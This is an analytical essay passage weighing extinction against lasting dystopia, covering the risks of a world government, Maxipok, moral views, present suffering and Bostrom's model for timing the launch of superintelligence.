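These estimates are the judgements of one economist, Caplan, who acknowledged that they involved guesswork. No world government has ever existed, so nobody has measured how often they become totalitarian. Caplan thought political unification mattered most, since his estimate is 250 times higher under a single world government than in a world that keeps as many countries as it has now. His figures also imply that he gave the world at most about a one in five chance of uniting, because he put the risk at a quarter under a world government and at 5 per cent overall.

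Caplan's overall estimate of 5 per cent is closer than it looks to Clare's estimate of about 0.3 per cent for permanent rule. Clare's covers about a century, while Caplan's covers ten, which comes to about 0.5 per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly.

Bostrom suggested in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. He had also suggested, in the 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?*, that a world government might start when a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology subdued the rest. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically, so his 25 per cent is mainly an estimate of how likely a democratic one is to decay.

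Caplan concluded more broadly from history that people underrate moderation and inaction, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. History is a biased guide to extinction, since nobody would be left to describe a problem that had killed everyone. Caplan was also confident because he took few of the dangers seriously. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. But he accepted that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

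### One per cent against five

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times.

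If a future without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected values are:

- without the world government, 0.99 × 1 = 0.99;
- with it, 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Remaining divided is better, although simply minimising existential risk would favour the world government. If the extinction risk is *e*, the two options are equally good when 1 − *e* = 0.95, so the world government becomes the better option when *e* rises above 5 per cent.

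The example assumes that the world government becomes no worse than mildly authoritarian. If there is also a chance *c* that totalitarians capture it permanently, and the resulting future is worth nothing, then the world government is worth 0.95 × (1 − *c*). The last column of the table instead gives a captured future a value of −1, making it as bad as a free future is good.

| Chance of capture | Value of the world government | Extinction risk needed to justify it | The same, if capture is worse than extinction |
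|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.94 | 6% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 0.71 | 29% | 54% |

If a world government had a 25 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian, as Caplan estimates, it would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were at least 29 per cent, or 54 per cent if life under the tyranny would be as bad as a free life is good. These figures ignore the chance that totalitarian world rule would arise anyway, but including it would hardly change them, because Caplan puts that chance at 0.1 per cent if the world stays divided.

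The world government looks better if the danger persists. If the 1 per cent risk returned every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without a world government would be about 94 per cent, which is slightly worse than 0.95. With a one-off 5 per cent chance of capture, the world government would be the better choice only if the danger lasted at least 11 centuries, and with a 25 per cent chance, at least 34 centuries. But the risk of capture could also return every century.

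A world government that only reduced the danger would be harder to justify. If it cut the extinction risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it would be worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.903, compared with 0.90 for staying divided. Even a 1 per cent chance of capture would make it worth less than staying divided.

### Protection with less central power

80,000 Hours accepts that strong international institutions might be necessary and that totalitarians might capture them. It is unsure how to weigh the risk of capture against the risk of not having the institutions. It recommends work on global institutions that prevent catastrophes while protecting human rights, and on defensive technologies, which would reduce the need for a world government if they made the dangers less deadly.

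Defensive technology against pandemics includes air filters, better masks, faster vaccines and tests that detect a new disease in sewage. None of these requires watching individuals. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters and masks prevent 70 per cent of infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average and the outbreak dies out. Bostrom favoured developing protective technologies early and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy he called *differential technological development*. Even a few years' delay helps if the defence arrives first, so the policy does not depend on preventing an invention forever.

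No defence may be enough against some weapons. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, the same filters and masks would still leave three new infections per case. Nielsen warned of "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented, so the only protection is not to discover them. Bostrom also thought attack might permanently keep its advantage over defence in some fields. People may also disagree about what counts as defensive. Encryption protects dissidents from a tyrant's police, but it also protects terrorists planning a pandemic.

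Inspectors could also control a few dangerous materials and machines instead of watching everyone. Bostrom suggested that laboratories order synthetic DNA from a small number of closely monitored suppliers rather than own the machines that make it, and that staff in the riskiest laboratories undergo background checks. Nuclear inspections already work in a similar way. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors track uranium and plutonium in most of the world, although they have far less authority than Baruch wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

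Limited inspection depends on governments' consent, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Inspection is also much harder in biology, where a weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Bostrom regarded such measures as a sensible place to start, but he pointed out that they cover only some dangers and may work only for a while.

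If people created a powerful world authority, they could try to limit its power. Bostrom proposed a surveillance system that could operate only with the permission of several independent parties and would reveal only what an investigation needed. This would protect people as long as the parties stayed independent, but one faction might gain the power to appoint them all.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major international laws and treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and that no single country or company should dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI. A time limit would suit a temporary danger, since the authority could lapse once better defences existed. But governments often renew emergency powers out of habit. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Spreading control among many countries makes it harder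 for any one group to seize power, but it also slows decisions, and Bostrom thought a newly discovered weapon might leave only hours or days to act.

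## How extinction, dystopia and present suffering are weighed

Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as likely as lasting dystopia may still have reason to worry more about dystopia, if she thinks it would be more than ten times as bad. How bad each would be depends on moral questions, such as whether happiness can make up for suffering and how much people in the far future count. The answers also affect how much weight to give to people who are suffering now, and whether to hurry or delay a technology that might end their suffering or kill everyone.

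### Comparing the losses

Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a lasting dystopia −*d*. If humanity dies out instead of reaching the good future, the loss is 1. If it falls into the dystopia, the loss is 1 + *d*. Dystopia is therefore the larger expected loss when

P(dystopia) × (1 + *d*) > P(extinction).

Suppose the chance of dystopia is 0.3 per cent and the chance of extinction is 3 per cent. If *d* is 1, so that the dystopia is as bad as the good future is good, the expected loss from dystopia is 0.6 per cent of a good future, compared with 3 per cent from extinction. Dystopia is the larger expected loss only if *d* is above 9. Combining estimates of AI takeover and human tyranny gives rough totals of 2 per cent for dystopia and 5.5 per cent for extinction, which lower that threshold to 1.75.

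The value of *d* depends on how many victims there are, how badly they live and for how long. In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) guessed that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. If a dystopia had as many inhabitants as the good future, and they suffered as intensely as the others would be happy, *d* would be between 4 and 10. In the 0.3 and 3 per cent example, dystopia would then be the larger loss only if *d* were above 9.

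Most tyrannies would not be that miserable. People in Kaczynski's shepherded society, who are comfortable but powerless, might have lives worth 0.3 on this scale, which makes *d* equal to −0.3 and the loss only 0.7. Duration matters even more. If a tyranny lasted 1,000 years, each as bad as a good year is good, and 999,000 good years followed, the loss would be 0.2 per cent of the value of a million good years. If people died out when the tyranny ended, the loss would be just over 100 per cent, nearly all of it from the extinction.

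Valuing extinction at 0 is also a simplification, because machines that replaced humanity might have experiences. If they created a world full of suffering workers, and that world had a value of −2, the loss from this kind of extinction would be 3. If the machines flourished, some people would think little of value had been lost.

Someone choosing what to work on also needs to know how much the work would reduce each risk. Suppose a year's work by one team could remove a hundredth of the 3 per cent risk of extinction or a tenth of the 0.3 per cent risk of dystopia. Each is a reduction of 0.03 percentage points, so preventing dystopia does more good if *d* is above zero. A small risk that few people have studied may be easier to reduce than a large one, though few may have studied it because nobody knows how to reduce it.

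### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to benefit everyone impartially, *Maxipok*, is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Lasting dystopia is an existential catastrophe, so the rule covers it as well as extinction, but under the rule the two are equally bad. The rule also gives no weight to improving a future that is already acceptable.

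The rule needs an assumption that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls *Dichotomy*. Under this assumption, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one worth almost nothing and the other worth a great deal, and nobody's actions can move the future outside these clusters. This differs slightly from the two-way split because it measures futures against the best that humanity could achieve. A world in which everyone is safe and comfortable has achieved broad benefit, but it might be mediocre on this scale if something vastly better was possible.

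To see why Maxipok needs the assumption, let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it. With catastrophe worth zero, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*. An action that changes *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₀ to *K*₁ therefore gains

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid it. Suppose *P* is 0.8 and *K* is 0.5. A project that raises *P* to 0.82 gains 0.01. A project that raises *K* to 0.55 gains 0.04, four times as much, but following Maxipok means choosing the first project. If Dichotomy is true, the second project is impossible because *K* can hardly change. If Dichotomy is false, following Maxipok can even mean taking harmful actions, such as setting up an authoritarian world government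 to remove a small risk of extinction.

### Three defences of the two categories

Bostrom suggested that many fairly good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. A society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what was possible might go on to achieve 90 per cent, because its people would gradually discover what is valuable and act on it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. Free societies could also fall short by acting out of self-interest or binding themselves to earlier decisions. Competition between cultures might push every society towards the same form, but that form need not be good, and people who understood the pressure could cooperate to resist it. Convergence is plausible only if people stay free to reconsider for a long time, which lock-in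 would prevent.

A second defence is that value has an upper limit which many futures would nearly reach. A future Earth might have a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, and an environment that has recovered. Few people would trade that world for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. One formula for this view sets value equal to *W*/(1 + *W*), where *W* is total happiness. A future with *W* = 9 is then worth 0.9, and a future with 11 times as much happiness is worth only 0.99.

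This defence works only if the limit is in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it but high enough that the present world is still far below it. A limit on total value also means that what people ought to do now could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on whether there are happy aliens.

The most serious difficulty is that suffering does not seem to have a similar limit. Suppose the solar system is about to fill with beings in agony, and using a machine would either end everything painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, one should use the machine only if the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10 per cent. Most people would find that more reasonable than treating the two hells as almost equally bad. But if good futures can be worth at most 1 and bad ones can get worse without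 limit, *d* could be enormous. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that about 10^22 star systems are within reach, so on this view even a minuscule chance of filling them with suffering could outweigh every possible good outcome. An argument meant to defend Maxipok would then imply that human survival is bad in expectation.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that did not devote itself to the best use would be worth almost nothing compared with one that did.

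Some evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral life. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so this preference suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as those moments. But nobody knows what minds very different from ours could feel, and the essay takes no firm position.

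Even if this third defence is right about value, different groups may control different parts of the future. If people who pursue the best use of resources control 30 per cent of them, the future achieves about 30 per cent of what was possible, which is in neither cluster. Someone who is uncertain about value, and so unsure whether outcomes fall into two clusters or spread out evenly, should also generally expect many outcomes in between.

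These objections refute the strict form of Dichotomy, but that form is easy to refute. The immortal dictator example shows that mediocre futures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. Maxipok could still be a useful rule of thumb if such futures are rare.

Some people support a focus on extinction for a different reason. Empires fall and values change, so perhaps only extinction affects the distant future. This would justify maximising the chance of survival and largely ignoring even dystopias, since they would not last. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this view on the grounds that lock-in during this century is at least as likely as extinction.

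### Survival and quality

MacAskill divided the task of improving the future into two parts. "Surviving" means avoiding any catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value, including permanent loss of control to worthless machines. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be if people survive in that sense, measured as a share of the best they could feasibly achieve.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving future would achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value. Removing all risk to survival would raise expected value by 2 per cent of the best possible (20 per cent × 10 per cent). Making the surviving futures perfect would raise it by 72 per cent (80 per cent × 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. Raising their quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

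If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* the quality of the future, the ratio between the two problems is

*S* × (1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*) × *F*).

The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last two show how the result can reverse.

| Chance of survival | Quality if people survive | Size of the quality problem relative to the survival problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
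| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.47 |

The fourth row is close to the two-way split because in it nearly every future without a catastrophe is excellent. The fifth row describes someone who expects AI to destroy almost everything of value. In both rows, survival is about twice as large a problem as quality.

The figure of 10 per cent is hard to judge because nobody knows what the best feasible future would be like. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill compared today's rich countries to Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth. A medieval peasant might have thought these countries had nearly everything worth having, though people who live in them know how much is still wrong. A future that we would call utopia might similarly be a small fraction as good as what was possible. But anyone who accepts an upper limit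 on value would probably put that utopia closer to 90 per cent of the best feasible future than to 10 per cent, which is near the fourth row.

The ratio also compares only the size of the problems, and survival may be much easier to improve. MacAskill considered this the strongest argument against his view, and claimed only that the two tasks deserve roughly similar priority. He pointed out that most people already want to survive, and estimated that Americans would collectively pay more than a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Far fewer people would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now.

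In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that survival could be bad if the future contained vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds, whereas improving the quality of the future was more reliably good. Another replied that it is hard to find actions that reliably improve quality. For example, giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from abuse, but if they could vote, they might soon outnumber and disempower humans. MacAskill accepted both points and added that a world that has to be saved from extinction is probably badly run, and its future may be worse than average.

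### What different moral views conclude

Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing and give a person born in a million years the same weight as a person alive today. If humanity kept its present size for another million years, about 100 trillion more people would be born, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10,000 would do as much good as saving everyone alive now. If the two-way split is true, total utilitarians have an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction and can treat most other aims as secondary. If it is false, they have to compare extinction with bad forms of lock-in, because a dystopia whose inhabitants' lives are worse than not existing is worse than extinction.

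People with *suffering-focused* views think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who set out this position for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets lead to utopia, some to a happy world that still contains serious suffering, and some to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile depends on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

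Suppose the future will contain 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who thinks 10 units of happiness are enough to outweigh one of suffering should want humanity to survive, but someone who thinks it takes 100 should not, if she considers nothing else. Althaus and Gloor expected more happiness than suffering, but they thought the ratio of a million to one that some of their colleagues had suggested was far too optimistic, partly because of factory farming.

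If the two-way split is true, even most people with suffering-focused views can welcome survival, because futures in which humanity survives would contain little misery relative to happiness. The exceptions are those who think no amount of happiness can outweigh severe suffering. If the split is false, people with suffering-focused views would mainly try to make the worst futures less likely. Althaus and Gloor argued that this may be easier than achieving utopia, which requires many things to go right at once.

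They also argued firmly against opposing other people's efforts to keep humanity alive. They recommended working alongside those efforts and concentrating on what could go wrong if humanity survives. Their reasons were that cooperation has practical benefits and that anyone may be wrong about morality. One way to handle this moral uncertainty is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible one finds it. Someone 70 per cent confident in total utilitarianism would give other views 30 per cent of the seats, and the representatives of those views could bargain for some of her effort.

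The third kind of view counts only people who already exist. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it would kill about 8.2 billion people, but the trillions who would never be born do not add to the loss. A tyranny that began in 200 years would hardly matter unless today's people were still alive to suffer under it.

| Moral view | If the two-way split is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
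| Total utilitarian | Preventing extinction comes first, even if it takes long delays | Preventing dystopia and improving the future may matter as much |
| Suffering-focused | Survival is usually welcome, and most of the suffering left to prevent is today's | Preventing dystopia and s-risks comes first |
| Only existing people count | Advanced technology offers a much longer life or an early death | The gains are smaller and survivors may live badly, so people should accept less risk |

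### Suffering that continues today

The World Bank estimates that just over 800 million people, about one in ten, lived on less than $3 a day in 2025. United Nations agencies estimate that about 670 million people were undernourished in 2024 and that 4.8 million children died before age five in 2023. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year and malaria about 600,000. Farmed animals suffer in much larger numbers.

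People already know how to prevent much of this suffering. About 37 in 1,000 children worldwide die before they turn five, compared with about 5 in rich countries. If every country matched the lower rate, more than 4 million fewer children would die each year. If the poorest 800 million people fall an average of a dollar a day short of the World Bank's poverty line, closing the gap would cost about 290 billion dollars a year, or 0.15 per cent of world output. Delivering the money would be difficult but would not require any new inventions.

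No existing treatment can prevent most of the deaths caused by ageing, dementia and many cancers. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or 62 million a year. If a new technology could prevent nearly all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to up to 62 million more deaths.

Haste could also kill people, because each extra percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths among those alive now. A year's delay would therefore prevent more of their deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. A reduction of 0.38 points would be enough if the technology could prevent only half of all deaths, or if its owners shared it with only half the world. The neglect of poor people in some oil states suggests that owners might restrict it in this way.

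### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considered only the interests of people who already exist, and left those of future generations for later work. This surprised many readers, because his earlier work had done much to persuade people to care about the far future.

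His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If building it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

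People can also wait to launch the technology while researchers make it safer. The table shows the delay that maximises life expectancy in Bostrom's basic timing model, using figures from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The columns show the risk that the technology kills everyone if people launch it now, and the rows show the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

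| Risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are best when the risk is high and research progresses slowly but steadily. Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, unless the initial risk is very high, and it soon becomes unnecessary if research is very fast.

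Bostrom expected research to progress fastest just after developers had a finished system they could test but had not yet released. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He summarised this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thought the launch date should depend on test results, so that repeated failures would lead to a longer wait.

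The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom argued that a policy that prioritises the worst off should therefore favour shorter delays. This argument is reasonable for the old and the sick, but weaker for the poor, many of whom die because they cannot get existing treatments, and who might not get new ones either.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom called the position abhorrent in present circumstances. He objected that Bostrom had left out future generations and replaced people's actual preferences with a calculation of how long and how well they would live. Haggstrom expected most people to reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argued that nobody should take such a step without informed consent from at least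 a solid majority of the world's population.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify risking humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality. Others pointed out that existing people care about their children's future and about humanity's. A defender of Bostrom answered that people behave as if they care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which most people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. But people can care about humanity's survival without thinking about it when they spend money.

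Bostrom replied that he was not claiming that only existing people matter, but that their interests were one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He added that concern for one's children favours delay, while concern for ageing parents favours haste. On consent, he said that one can analyse a choice without claiming the right to make it, as a doctor might for a patient. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but the surgery comparison still leaves out that most of the people affected have not consented.

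The 97 per cent figure should not persuade anyone on its own, because average life expectancy would also favour a treatment that was certain to kill 95 people in every 100 and let the other five live 1,400 years. The average would be 70 years instead of 40. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving each extra year of a long life less value than the one before. If they also assume that success doubles the quality of life, and discount future benefits by 3 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.1 years at 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress.

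The basic timing model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate, about 205 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. People do have about 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths come late in that period. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, which is closer to what today's population will face over the next decade, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months in the same example.

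Counting future generations makes the best delay longer still. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, and the rest of the example stays the same, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years. By then the risk from launching has fallen below 1 per cent. Binder was surprised that risks of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity under some assumptions. He also warned that selfish developers would accept higher risks, so giving them better safety methods might only encourage them to launch sooner.

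None of Bostrom's models includes a future in which people survive but live badly. He noted that some people might survive a takeover by misaligned AI, and treated this as a reason to accept a higher risk of takeover. If lasting dystopia is possible, survival could be a reason to accept less risk. If there is a 5 per cent chance that people will live for 1,400 years in a dystopia with *d* equal to 9, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in the simplest model falls from 97 per cent to 47 per cent.

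Delay has dangers besides the deaths that happen in the meantime. Bostrom warned that governments might exempt military projects from a pause, or that development might move to less careful countries. A temporary ban could become permanent, and the system that enforced it could lead towards totalitarian rule. He thought the least dangerous pause was for the leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work. That requires no enforcement, but it ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026, he estimated that lead at only a few months.
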